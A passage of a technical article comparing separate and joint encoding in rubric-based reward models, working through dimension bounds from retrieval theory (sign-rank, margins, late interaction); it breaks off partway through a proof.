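# Separate and joint encoding in reward models: what scoring a response and a criterion apart can miss

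## Two ways to score a response against a criterion

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model, the policy, which is usually a language model. Developers may use best-of-N, in which the policy writes N responses to a prompt and they keep the one with the highest score. They may also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Optimisation pressure is the strength of this push towards high scores, and it grows with N in best-of-N and with the length of training in reinforcement learning. The stronger the pressure, the greater the chance that a response is favoured because the reward model misjudges it.

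Many reward models now score a response against a written criterion, such as "advises the patient to call an ambulance". In joint encoding, the model reads the response and the criterion together. In separate encoding, it turns each text into numbers independently, then compares the numbers. Separate encoding takes much less computation when there are many responses and criteria, because a system can store and reuse the numbers. However, no part of the model reads the response alongside the criterion.

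### From preferences to written criteria

The older kind of reward model learns from comparisons. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the chosen response above the score of the rejected one. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes this score as a proxy for human judgment. It is a single number, and it is hard to tell what went into it. Such models also tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting, and they need large volumes of comparisons, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues note in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A program can check mathematics with a known answer or code with tests, so no reward model is necessary there, but medical advice and creative writing have no such check.

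Written criteria can cover those cases. A rubric is a set of these criteria, often with a weight for each. Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons for switching to rubrics: people can read why a response scored as it did, developers can decide which qualities to reward, and the rubrics can evolve with the policy, so that the policy keeps improving without outside supervision. Wolfe's essay *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* adds a practical reason. When a developer changes a safety rule, the old comparisons go out of date and someone has to collect new ones, whereas a written rule only needs an edit. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics are useful even where an automatic check exists, because a right-or-wrong check covers only the final answer, not the reasoning that led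 to it.

Gunjal and colleagues turn a rubric into a reward with a weighted average. For a prompt x, a response r and criteria c₁ to cₖ with weights w₁ to wₖ,

reward(x, r) = Σⱼ wⱼ · s(r, cⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where s(r, cⱼ) is 1 if the response meets the criterion, given the prompt, and 0 if it does not. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and sampled 16 responses per prompt during training, so that judging each criterion on its own takes between 112 and 320 verdicts for one prompt. In a cheaper variant the judge, a language model, reads the whole rubric at once and gives one mark. That variant did best. It improved on a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, though the same model served as judge in training and in the test.

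*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) lists among the problems of rubric rewards that a longer rubric needs more requests to the judge. Separate encoding becomes attractive when the number of verdicts is a burden.

### Three designs and what they cost

The designs and much of the evidence come from search engines, where the query corresponds to the criterion and the document to the response.

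A dual encoder computes

s(r, c) = f(r) · g(c)

Here f turns the response, normally together with its prompt, into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and g does the same for the criterion. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. In *Poly-encoders*, Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) call this design a bi-encoder and write that its major advantage is that a system can compute the embeddings for a fixed set of texts once and cache them.

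Late interaction keeps more of each text. Khattab and Zaharia introduced it in *ColBERT* (2020), a search model that stores one vector for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. With vectors g₁(c), g₂(c) and so on for the criterion, and f₁(r), f₂(r) and so on for the response, the score is

s(r, c) = Σᵢ maxⱼ gᵢ(c) · fⱼ(r)

MaxSim matches each criterion vector with the most similar response vector, then adds up these similarities to get the score. A token's vector depends on the other words in its own text, but not on anything in the other text.

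A cross-encoder computes

s(r, c) = h(r, c)

where h is one model that reads both texts as a single input. In a transformer, the usual architecture, every token of the criterion can then affect every token of the response at every layer, and the other way round. A last linear layer reduces the result to a score. A language model that judges a response with the criterion in its prompt also encodes jointly, although it usually writes its verdict out as text.

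Suppose we score 1,000 responses against the same 20 criteria, which makes 20,000 pairs. The table assumes that each response is 800 tokens long and each criterion is 30.

| Design | Encoder passes | Stored for each response | Work left for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 | 1 vector | 1 dot product |
| Late interaction | 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 | 800 vectors | 24,000 dot products, then MaxSim |
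| Cross-encoder | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | nothing that serves for another criterion | a full encoder pass |

A dot product takes so little compute compared with a pass through a large model that the dual encoder's 20,000 add almost nothing. Late interaction needs 480 million dot products and multiplies the storage by the number of tokens, a problem that Ji, Jain and colleagues stress in *Efficient Document Ranking with Learnable Late Interactions* (2024). Adding a twenty-first criterion takes one more pass in a system with stored response vectors, compared with 1,000 for a cross-encoder.

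The saving is this large only because every criterion is applied to all 1,000 responses. In the training set-up of Gunjal and colleagues, each prompt has its own rubric, so each criterion is applied to just 16 responses. With 20 criteria, separate encoding then takes 36 passes and joint encoding takes 320, a ratio of about a ninth, compared with about a twentieth in the larger example. A joint judge can also read all 20 criteria in one input, which reduces the larger example's 20,000 passes to 1,000 longer ones.

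### What reading together adds

Suppose a prompt contains a patient's note, which lists a prescription for 250 mg of an antibiotic three times a day, and an instruction to write a letter to the patient. The policy writes a clear and friendly letter that gives the dose as 500 mg. The letter therefore fails one criterion in the rubric, "states the dose given in the patient's note".

A cross-encoder takes the note, the letter and the criterion as one input. When it processes the word "dose" in the criterion, it can use the figures in both the note and the letter, so the score can depend on whether they agree. A dual encoder has to encode the note and the letter as a vector without access to the criterion. The vector works like a general summary, such as "a letter to a patient about an antibiotic, with instructions and a warning about side effects". A dot product with the criterion's vector can't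 show whether the doses agree unless the encoder already compared the two figures and recorded the result.

When a model encodes the response separately, the response's vector might keep the detail that one criterion needs. But the vector has a fixed length, and it also has to work for "mentions the penicillin allergy", "gives the date of the next appointment" and criteria that haven't been written yet. Reading the two texts together avoids this problem, because the criterion affects which details the model picks out of the response. Humeau and colleagues call the result a "candidate-sensitive input representation". Here, an interaction means that how the model processes one text depends on the other.

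Late interaction lies between the two. It keeps a separate vector for each token, so the figure in "500 mg" is less likely to get lost. But the encoder still computes those vectors without using the criterion, so "dose" may match well with "500 mg" whether or not 500 is the right figure.

The wording of a criterion affects how difficult the comparison is. "States that the dose is 250 mg" puts the correct figure into the criterion's own vector, so the response encoder no longer needs the note, though it must still preserve the figure in the letter. Gunjal and colleagues also call for self-contained criteria, but their reason is that a judge should be able to assess each one in isolation. Rubrics commonly involve negation and exact matching, which *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) lists among the things often lost in compression into a vector.

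### Where the split falls

Separate encoding need not divide the response from the criterion. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, describe a scorer that decides which level of a rubric a response reaches. The conversation, the response and the criterion go into the encoder together. Each description of a level goes in alone, and the level whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the first one is the most likely verdict. (Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one.)

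With this split, the encoder can compare the two doses because the response and the criterion are in the same input. The difficulty returns if the dose is in a level description, such as "level 5: gives 250 mg, three times a day, with food". Paramasivam and Rajkumar list this as a limitation for verdicts that depend on checking a specific fact against the rubric. Storing the level vectors avoids re-encoding long descriptions, but each pair of response and criterion still needs its own pass. The example above therefore needs 20,000 passes again, plus 100 for the descriptions if every criterion has five levels.

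An ordinary reward model with a single score does not have the problem in this form, though its formula looks much the same. By default it is a language model that reads prompt and response together, with a small linear layer, the head, on top, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes it as

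reward(x, r) = φ · e(x, r)

where e(x, r) is the embedding of prompt and response and φ is the head. This is a dot product of two vectors, as in a dual encoder. The difference is that φ is the same for every response. There is one unwritten criterion, roughly "what the people who compared responses preferred", and it holds throughout training, so training can shape the embedding to carry exactly what this head needs. A cross-encoder ends in a fixed linear layer as well. The dot product does no harm by itself, then. What counts is whether the requirement was in the input, or fixed during training, when the model made the vector. A model with twenty fixed heads for twenty fixed criteria would escape the problem too, but it would need more training for the twenty-first.

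### Limits of representation and limits of learning

Separate encoding does not by itself rule out any judgment. If each vector were a complete copy of its text, the final comparison could be a model that unpacks both copies and reads them together, which would lose no information but save no computation. The general definition of a dual encoder in *End-to-End Retrieval in Continuous Space* (2018) allows a neural network as the final comparison, but the paper chooses cosine similarity because it permits fast search for the nearest vectors.

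Even a plain dot product is enough if the vectors may be as long as necessary. For a known list of m criteria, give the response one entry per criterion:

f(r) = (h(r, c₁), …, h(r, cₘ))

Let g(cⱼ) have a 1 in place j and 0 everywhere else. Then f(r) · g(cⱼ) is exactly the cross-encoder's score h(r, cⱼ), because the response encoder has already computed the score for every criterion. *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024), a paper on recommending clothes to customers, gives a more general proof. A polynomial can approximate any continuous score on bounded inputs as closely as one likes. Each term of the polynomial is a product of a part that depends only on the customer and a part that depends only on the article, so the whole sum is a dot product with one entry per term. The theorem does not limit the number of terms. *In defense of dual-encoders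 for neural ranking* (Menon, Jayasumana and Kim, 2022) also proves that dual encoders with long enough vectors can model a broad class of scores.

Any loss must therefore come from the length of the vectors, the simplicity of the final comparison, or learning. The first two set limits of representation. If the vectors are too short or the comparison is too simple, no encoder can produce the right scores, so more data or a better training method cannot help. Those changes may help with a limit of learning, where the right encoder exists but training does not find it.

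Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, separate the two in a formula. A table of correct scores is a sum of simple patterns, each a product of one number per response and one number per criterion. Let σₖ be the strength of the k-th strongest pattern. A dual encoder with vectors of length d has room for d patterns, and for the best one available

squared error ≤ Σₖ₍ₖ>d₎ σₖ² + error of the encoders

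No encoder can get its error below the sum over the patterns that did not fit in the vector. If the patterns' strengths fall off quickly, a short vector loses little. If they are all equal, as when the task is to say whether two strings are identical, the vector has to be nearly as long as the number of possible strings to reproduce the values closely. But Ji and colleagues prove that two vectors per text are enough for any continuous score if a small trained network replaces the dot product.

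Evidence from search suggests that learning can be the tighter limit. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors of 20 datasets fixed. For each query, they used the correct answers to compute a vector that ranks the right documents as high as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors recovered more than 95% of the right documents. Trained query encoders, which have to produce the vector from the query's text, rarely recovered more than 50% and often recovered less than 25%. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match with documents, two fine-tuned encoders recovered 96% and 98% on their training queries, but only 15% and 25% on new ones. Training therefore produced good vectors for the queries it used, but not a rule for making them that worked on unseen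 text.

Wikum and colleagues also construct a retrieval task that a small network could perform perfectly but that is hard to learn. Any learner that uses only aggregate statistics of its data would need exponentially many of those statistics to do better than chance, and under some conditions this includes ordinary gradient training. The construction relies on parities, where changing one word can change the whole answer, so it proves that such tasks exist but doesn't show how common they are. Menon and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation for part of the gap. In their experiments, dual encoders overfitted to accidental correlations in the training set, and changing the training method reduced the effect.

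It is uncertain how far the 95% carries over to reward models. In most of these datasets, a query has few right documents. The exception was a collection of medical papers with a median of 529 right documents per query, and there the computed vectors fell short of the mark. The corresponding table for a reward model is the satisfaction matrix, which records which responses (columns) meet which criteria (rows). This matrix can easily be more like the medical collection than the other datasets, since 400 of 1,000 responses may well meet an ordinary criterion.

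## Proofs about one vector per text

The number of entries a dual encoder's vectors need depends on the pattern of yes and no in the satisfaction matrix. Some patterns need only a few dozen entries even with millions of criteria, while others need thousands. To isolate this question, mathematicians let both encoders produce any vectors with a given number of entries and ask which satisfaction matrices a dot product still can't reproduce.

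### Criteria that fit easily

Suppose that the response vector is a checklist of 24 features, with a 1 for each feature the response has and a 0 for each one it lacks. Three of the entries are a for "names the drug", b for "gives the dose" and c for "uses medical jargon". A response names the drug and gives the dose without using jargon exactly when

a + b − c ≥ 2

The sum a + b − c reaches 2 only if a and b are both 1 and c is 0. This sum is the dot product of the checklist with a criterion vector that has 1, 1 and −1 in those three places and 0 in the other 21. The vectors can also include the threshold. If every response vector ends in an extra 1 and the criterion vector ends in an extra −1.5, the score is positive for responses that meet the criterion and negative for the rest.

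A single threshold also covers "all of these", "none of these", "at least one of these" and "at least three of these five". *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) gives the exact vector length needed for one such family. Twenty-four features have about 16.8 million subsets, and each subset gives a criterion of the form "at least one of these is present". Vectors with 25 dimensions get every verdict right for all of these criteria and all possible checklists, and 24 dimensions are too few.

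So a dot product can handle negation. If trained encoders often lose it, as Shah and colleagues report, the cause must be in what the encoders put into the vectors. A single threshold on the checklist can't express an "and" of several "or"s, so that case needs extra entries or a richer comparison.

### Sign-rank and a hard case

The satisfaction matrix has +1 where a response meets a criterion and −1 where it fails. A dual encoder with d dimensions produces a matrix of scores whose rank is at most d. The sign-rank of the satisfaction matrix is the smallest rank of any real matrix whose signs match it everywhere, so it is the fewest dimensions that can get every verdict right with a threshold of zero. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that giving each criterion its own threshold lowers this number by at most one.

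The sign-rank can't exceed the number of criteria, so a fixed rubric of 20 criteria never needs more than 20 dimensions. A high sign-rank matters only when a reward model scores responses against many criteria, for instance because every prompt has its own rubric.

The standard hard case is parity. Take the same 24 features and the same 16.8 million subsets, but change the criterion to "an odd number of this subset is present". A theorem that Jürgen Forster published in 2002 gives a lower bound for any square table S with N rows and N columns of +1 and −1:

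sign-rank ≥ N / ‖S‖

‖S‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. Any two different parity criteria agree on exactly half of the possible checklists, so their rows are perpendicular. This makes ‖S‖ equal to √N, the smallest value it can have. With N = 2²⁴, the bound is 2²⁴ / 2¹² = 4,096 dimensions, compared with 25 for "at least one". Every two additional features double the bound. Weller and colleagues give 4,096 as the upper end of the range for current embedding models, so 26 features would be too many for those models.

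A reward model doesn't need perfect verdicts, though, and tolerance for mistakes weakens the result a great deal. Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, let each criterion misjudge a fixed share ε of the responses, however one weights the responses. For parity over m features, the necessary length is then at most

m^O(√m · log(1/ε))

This grows more slowly than any fixed power of the table's size, whereas Forster's bound grows as the square root of that size. The O notation leaves out a constant, so we can't calculate a number for 24 features from the formula. Bindua and colleagues also prove that the length must grow at least in proportion to m.

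### Whether rubrics resemble parity

In a parity criterion, adding or removing any one feature reverses the verdict, whatever else the response contains. Few written requirements work this way. "Gives the weight in kilograms or in pounds, but not both" is a parity of two features, a and b, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The vector needs only one extra entry for it, the product ab, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. Covering every pair among 24 features takes 276 extra entries. The number of extra entries becomes very large only when a criterion combines many features in this way.

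Exact matching needs few dimensions, even though it also depends on a single detail. Suppose the criteria are "states that the dose is 1 mg", "states that the dose is 2 mg" and so on up to 1,000 mg, and each response states one dose. Each criterion then fits one dose out of 1,000. Alon and colleagues show that the table of matches has a sign-rank of 3, however many doses there are. The doses can be placed around a circle, where a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. But neighbouring doses are so close together that, for vectors of length one, the right dose scores 1 and the next one scores about 0.99998. With one dimension per dose, the scores could be 1 and 0.

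The next example is harder and more like a rubric item. "Covers most of the points on list A" is an easy criterion, because one threshold on a count decides it. Bun, Mande and Thaler (2019), in *Sign-Rank Can Increase Under Intersection*, study the criterion "covers most of list A and most of list B", where the lists may be any selections from n features. To represent all such criteria, the vectors need n^Θ(log n) dimensions, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. A rubric can avoid the problem by splitting the requirement into two criteria. A dual encoder can score each one with a single threshold, and the system can then combine the two verdicts. This is a reason to write criteria that each contain one requirement.

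Tables without any pattern need the longest vectors. Bindua and colleagues show that if coin tosses fill an N × N table, the vectors need at least of the order of N/log²N dimensions, even when the encoder may make mistakes. Coin tosses are a poor model of written criteria, which have reasons behind their verdicts. But Bindua and colleagues also show that long vectors can be necessary for tables with a low VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of responses that the criteria can divide in every possible way, and it governs how many labelled examples a learner needs. Some N × N tables with a VC dimension of 2 still need at least about √N/log²N dimensions, even when mistakes are allowed. For such a table, a model that reads both texts could in principle learn any one criterion from a small number of labelled responses, while a dual encoder would need very long vectors.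 The proof shows that these tables exist but does not give a written criterion that produces one.

### What a margin costs

The circle of doses shows that sign-rank alone overstates what short vectors can do in practice. A score that has the right sign by only 0.00001 is little use if rounding a stored vector or rephrasing a sentence shifts it by more than that. The revised version of the paper by Weller and colleagues therefore includes a bound that depends on the margin, the gap between the lowest score among responses that meet the criterion and the highest among those that fail it.

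Suppose there are n responses and, for every set of k of them, one criterion that exactly those k meet. This gives C(n,k) criteria, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each response and each criterion has a vector of length one. Let γ be half the margin, so that for some threshold τ, the responses that meet a criterion score at least τ + γ on it and the others score at most τ − γ.

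1. Take two criteria with vectors u and u′. Their sets are different but equally large, so some response meets only the criterion of u and another meets only that of u′. Call the vectors of these responses v and v′.
2. Under u, the response v must score at least 2γ more than v′, so u · (v − v′) ≥ 2γ. Under u′ the order is reversed, so u′ · (v′ − v) ≥ 2γ. Adding the two gives (u − u′) · (v − v′) ≥ 4γ.
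3. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so v − v′ has length at most 2. It follows that u − u′ has length at least 2γ.
4. Since any two criterion vectors are at least 2γ apart, balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All of these balls lie inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. The small balls together can't have more volume than the large one, so C(n,k) · γᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ.

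Taking logarithms gives

d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

At γ = 0.1, the formula works out to these minimum lengths:

| Number of responses | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 52 | 120 |

All of these are far below the usual embedding size, even the bottom right entry, which covers every way of choosing 25 responses from a million.

For larger k, the formula understates the difficulty. With k = 100 and a million responses, it gives 425 dimensions, but no number of dimensions would be enough. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that when criteria pick out every set of k responses from a much larger collection, γ can't exceed about 1/(2√k) in any dimension. This limit is 0.1 at k = 25, 0.05 at k = 100 and 0.016 at k = 1,000.

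Reward models don't face every possible set of responses. They face a list of criteria that people or language models have written, and the proof carries over to such a list without change. Nothing in the five steps requires that all sets occur, only that the criteria pick out different sets of the same size. With M criteria, then,

d ≥ log M / log(1 + 1/γ)

For a million criteria and γ = 0.1, this comes to 13.8 / 2.4, which rounds up to 6 dimensions. A trillion criteria would require 12. If all criteria share one threshold, the sets don't have to be equally large, because a single response on which two criteria disagree is enough to keep their vectors 2γ apart.

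A large number of criteria therefore doesn't by itself show that separate scoring fails. The packing argument also doesn't show that 6 dimensions are enough, since it depends only on the number of criteria and not on how their verdicts overlap. It gives the same result whether the million criteria are simple checks on a few features or parities.

### An experiment with free vectors

Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the vectors need. They removed the encoders and texts and let an optimiser adjust the vectors directly, using the correct answers as training data. No real model could do better with the same training procedure, because it has to derive its vectors from text. They set k = 2, with one query for every pair of documents, and added documents until the optimiser could no longer reach 100% accuracy. Their LIMIT dataset uses the same all-pairs pattern for 46 documents,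 and 12 dimensions were enough for the directly optimised vectors there.

The largest solvable number of documents very closely followed a cubic curve in the number of dimensions, d. Extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested, the curve gives 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. These figures look like a limit on web search, which covers many more pages.

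But the curve describes the training procedure rather than the geometry. An older construction, which Bangachev and colleagues restate, needs only 2k + 1 dimensions for criteria that k responses each meet, so 5 dimensions are enough for all pairs of any number of documents. It gives each response its own number t and the vector

(1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ)

The dot product with a criterion vector is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the vector's entries. A polynomial of degree 2k can change sign 2k times, so it can be positive at k chosen points and negative at all the others.

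Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with two loss functions, on up to 240 documents. With InfoNCE, the loss Weller and colleagues had used, the necessary vector length again grew with the number of documents. With a sigmoid loss, it stayed close to 5. InfoNCE raises each correct document's score relative to all the others, including the other correct one, so the two correct documents compete. It can penalise vectors that separate correct from incorrect documents perfectly, if the two correct ones have unequal scores. The sigmoid loss treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no classification.

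That difference should matter more for reward models. If 400 of 1,000 responses meet a criterion, InfoNCE makes the 400 correct responses compete with one another. A loss that evaluates each response separately fits a satisfaction matrix better, although neither team tested one on reward data.

The five-dimensional polynomial construction is still impractical. For 46 documents, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin γ of about 0.00000001, which ordinary rounding would erase.

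### Why short vectors can serve large collections

Bangachev and colleagues start from a puzzle. Search engines work well with about 1,000 dimensions and millions or billions of documents, which is hard to square with a strict limit on dimension. Their main theorem resolves it by keeping the margin in view. For a given table of verdicts, let γ* be the best γ that vectors of unlimited length could achieve. Then vectors of length

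d = O( log(min(n, M)) / γ*² )

achieve nearly the same γ, where n is the number of responses and M the number of criteria. Going from a million responses to a billion multiplies this length by at most 1.5, provided that γ* stays the same.

The proof reduces the number of dimensions by random projection, which roughly preserves the lengths of a given collection of vectors. Bangachev and colleagues use a geometric fact to make the necessary number of dimensions depend only on the number of responses and the margin. If the projection had to preserve the score of every pair, it would also depend on the number of criteria. For each criterion, the proof reverses the vectors of the responses that fail it. A criterion vector with half-margin γ exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least γ, so the projection only has to preserve the lengths of these averages.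 Every weighted average is close to a plain average of about 1/γ² of the vectors, which leaves few enough averages to preserve in a small number of dimensions. The criterion vectors are not projected, because the geometric fact guarantees that suitable new ones exist in the smaller space.

When criteria pick out every set of k responses, the theorem gives a length of the order of k · log n. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a length of the order of k · log(n/k) is also necessary in this case to keep γ near its maximum of 1/(2√k). The earlier packing bound left a gap of a factor of log k.

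This is the strongest theoretical case for separate encoding, because it applies to any table, including the satisfaction matrix of a reward model. But how useful the guarantee is depends on γ*, which in turn depends on the criteria. For the checklist criteria, one can work it out by hand. With 24 features written as +1 and −1, "A and B but not C" has a γ of 1/√72, or 0.12, in 24 dimensions. For parity over the same features, a bound that Bangachev and colleagues also use limits γ* to at most 1/4,096 in any number of dimensions, which makes the theorem's guarantee too weak to be useful. The O notation also omits a constant. The theorem explains why the number of dimensions needed grows slowly with the size of a collection, but a developer can't use it to determine whether 1,024 dimensions are enough for a particular set of rubrics.

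### Criteria that half the responses meet

Several of the reassuring results depend on each query having only a few relevant documents. The construction with 2k + 1 dimensions, where k is the number of relevant documents per query, needs only 5 dimensions for k = 2. If 500 of 1,000 responses meet a criterion, it needs 1,001, which is more than giving each response its own dimension would take. Criteria that nearly every response meets are as easy as criteria that hardly any response meets, because yes and no can be swapped. The guarantee is weakest for criteria that about half the responses meet, which are also the most useful for telling responses apart.

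In the extreme case, a set of criteria picks out every possible half of 1,000 responses. The table of these criteria and responses has a VC dimension of 500. Alon and colleagues show that the sign-rank is never smaller than the VC dimension, so the vectors need at least 500 dimensions to get every sign right. Bindua and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions must still grow in proportion to the VC dimension when mistakes are allowed. But the table would contain about 10²⁹⁹ criteria, far more than any set of rubrics contains.

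A criterion isn't hard just because half of all possible checklists satisfy it. Half contain the feature "names the drug", which can be checked from a single entry of the vector. Half also satisfy any given parity. The difficulty depends on whether many criteria draw on the same moderate number of underlying features in simple ways. If they do, the vectors can hold those features, whatever share of responses passes. Rubrics for one kind of task, such as letters to patients, plausibly have this structure, since many of them cover doses, warnings and tone. Rubrics that check a different fact for each prompt have it to a lesser degree.

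### Good vectors that training does not find

All these results assume that the encoders can produce any vectors the geometry permits. The hard-to-learn retrieval task that Wikum and colleagues published in October 2026 shows how this assumption can fail.

In this construction, a query is a list of which of P keywords it contains. Each document has a code of a few bits, and its vector lists those bits as +1 and −1. A hidden rule assigns a group of keywords to each position in the code. The query gets a code too, in which each bit records whether the query contains an odd number of keywords from that position's group. The right documents are those whose codes are the same as the query's or nearly the same. Replacing "insulated" with "lightweight" in a query for a waterproof jacket can therefore make an entirely different set of documents the right ones.

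In the construction by Wikum and colleagues, the vectors need only as many dimensions as the code has bits, which is the logarithm of the number of documents. The whole parity lies inside the query, so one encoder can compute it alone. In the example with 24 features, the parity was over features of the response that the criterion selected, so neither encoder could compute it alone and the vectors needed very many dimensions.

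The rule is hard to learn from averages over the training data. There are exponentially many possible rules, and Wikum and colleagues choose them so that any two give the same code for a random query only as often as chance would. An average then comes out almost the same for nearly all of the rules, so each measurement excludes only a few candidates and the learner needs a great many measurements. A learner that examines single examples needs only about 2P of them, because each example supplies a set of linear equations about the hidden rule, which can be solved by ordinary elimination.

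The proof gives no reason to expect joint encoding to do better. It applies to any method of choosing documents, not just a dot product between vectors, so a cross-encoder that learns from the same kind of averages would also fail.

### Orderings and totals

Many rubrics ask how well a response does something, such as how clearly it explains a risk. The scores then have to put the responses in the right order, which is more demanding than separating two groups. Rozonoyer, You and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Ranking*, consider a dual encoder that should be able to produce every ordering of k documents, given the right query. They score by distance, which orders vectors of length one in the same way as a dot product. In d dimensions, k points allow at most k²ᵈ different orderings by distance, whereas k documents have k! orderings in total. The encoder must therefore fall short unless

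d ≥ ln k! / (2 ln k)

The number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k/2. It is 6 for the 16 responses per prompt that Gunjal and colleagues sampled in training, and 428 for 1,000 responses, whereas picking out any two of 1,000 responses took 5.

As with sets, a reward model would need every ordering only if its criteria were so varied that any order of the responses could be correct for some criterion. With m graded criteria, m dimensions are enough to reproduce all the scores exactly, and therefore the orderings. The result of Rozonoyer and colleagues is a concern for a general-purpose scorer that has to rank large pools of responses by criteria nobody has written yet.

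Rubrics also require scores to be comparable across criteria. A search engine only compares documents for the same query, so scores can run from 0.5 to 0.9 for one query and from 0.28 to 0.32 for another. A rubric reward adds scores across criteria. Suppose responses score 0.9 if they meet criterion 1 and 0.5 if they don't, while the scores for criterion 2 are 0.32 and 0.28. If criterion 2 has twice the weight, a response that meets only criterion 2 should beat one that meets only criterion 1 by 2 points to 1. But their weighted sums are 0.5 + 2 × 0.32 = 1.14 and 0.9 + 2 × 0.28 = 1.46, so the wrong response wins, even though the scores for each criterion rank the responses correctly.

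Adding raw dot products has a further effect, which follows from the algebra:

Σⱼ wⱼ · (f(r) · g(cⱼ)) = f(r) · (Σⱼ wⱼ · g(cⱼ))

The whole rubric reduces to one criterion vector, the weighted sum of the separate ones. An unusually high score on one criterion can therefore make up for failing another, and optimisation pressure on a policy favours responses that score this way.

The remedy is to compare each score with a threshold and record a 1 or a 0 before adding. The dot products then only have to have the correct signs, and the results on sign-rank and margin apply directly. Without this step, the scores have to be close to 1 and 0, which can take far more dimensions. In the example of the 1,000 doses, 3 dimensions give the right signs, but reproducing the values closely takes nearly 1,000. Using a different threshold for each criterion saves at most one dimension over a common threshold,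 and setting them takes labelled responses for each criterion. A criterion written for a new prompt has no labelled responses, so its vector must suit a threshold fixed in advance.

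## Proofs about late interaction and richer comparisons

Late interaction keeps many vectors for each text, so its final comparison can do more than a single dot product. Its advantage is clearest for criteria that join several "or"s with an "and", which a single threshold on a checklist of features can't express. Researchers proved in 2026 that the gap between one vector and many can be exponential for such criteria.

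### A criterion with two clauses

Suppose a letter to a patient has to meet the criterion "gives the dose in milligrams or in tablets, and gives the phone number of the clinic or the doctor". If A, B, C and D stand for the four features, the criterion is "(A or B) and (C or D)". A dual encoder that stores a checklist of these features gives them weights p, q, r and s, and scores a letter by adding up the weights of the features present.

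| Features in the letter | Meets the criterion | Weighted sum | MaxSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | yes | p + r | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B and D | yes | q + s | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A and B | no | p + q | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| C and D | no | r + s | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The weighted sums of the two letters that meet the criterion add up to p + q + r + s, and so do those of the two letters that fail it. If both passing letters scored above a threshold and both failing letters scored below it, these totals would differ. So no choice of weights can separate the passing letters from the failing ones.

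For MaxSim, the criterion has one vector per clause, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A letter has one vector for each feature it contains, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for A. Each clause is scored by its best match among the letter's vectors, so A and B together score no higher on the first clause than A alone. Extra features for one clause therefore can't make up for having none for the other, and a threshold of 1.5 gives all four correct verdicts.

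With longer vectors, the dual encoder can score this criterion correctly. Let a, b, c and d be 1 for features that are present and 0 otherwise. The sum ac + ad + bc + bd is at least 1 exactly when the letter meets the criterion, so the response vector needs an entry for each product. Covering every two-clause criterion over 24 features takes 276 products, if the clauses share no features. By the same method, four clauses take 10,626 and eight take 735,471.

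### Why rubrics contain such criteria

A written requirement often has several mandatory parts, and there may be more than one way to satisfy each part. An example is "gives a source, and names either the date or the author". A single vector can still handle this example because only one part offers a choice. If the source counts for two points and the date and author count for one each, the total is at least 3 exactly when the response meets the criterion. The difficulty begins when two parts offer a choice, as in "names the study or links to it, and gives the date or the author".

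ColBERT can lose this advantage because it produces a vector for each token of the criterion, not for each clause. If the words for A, B, C and D have separate vectors, MaxSim counts how many of the four features a letter has, and all four letters score 2. To tell them apart, the encoder has to give the words for A and B a shared vector, such as (1, 1, 0, 0), and do the same for C and D. Letters that meet the criterion then score 4 and the others score 2. Which words belong together depends only on the criterion, so an encoder that never sees the response could learn this grouping.

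### An exponential gap

*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for criteria with m clauses. To rank every response that meets a criterion above every response that fails it, a dual encoder needs 2^Ω(m) dimensions, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to m. With late interaction, the total size of a text's vectors only has to grow as m⁶.

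In their hard case, a response is a checklist of N features. Each of the m clauses lists 4m² alternatives, and each alternative requires one particular feature to be present or absent. The late-interaction scorer works as follows:

1. The response has one vector per feature on the checklist. The vector for feature j has a 1 in place j if the feature is present, a −1 there if it is absent, and 0 everywhere else.
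2. The criterion has one vector per clause. It has 1/(2m) in the places of features that the clause wants present, −1/(2m) in the places of features it wants absent, and 0 elsewhere.
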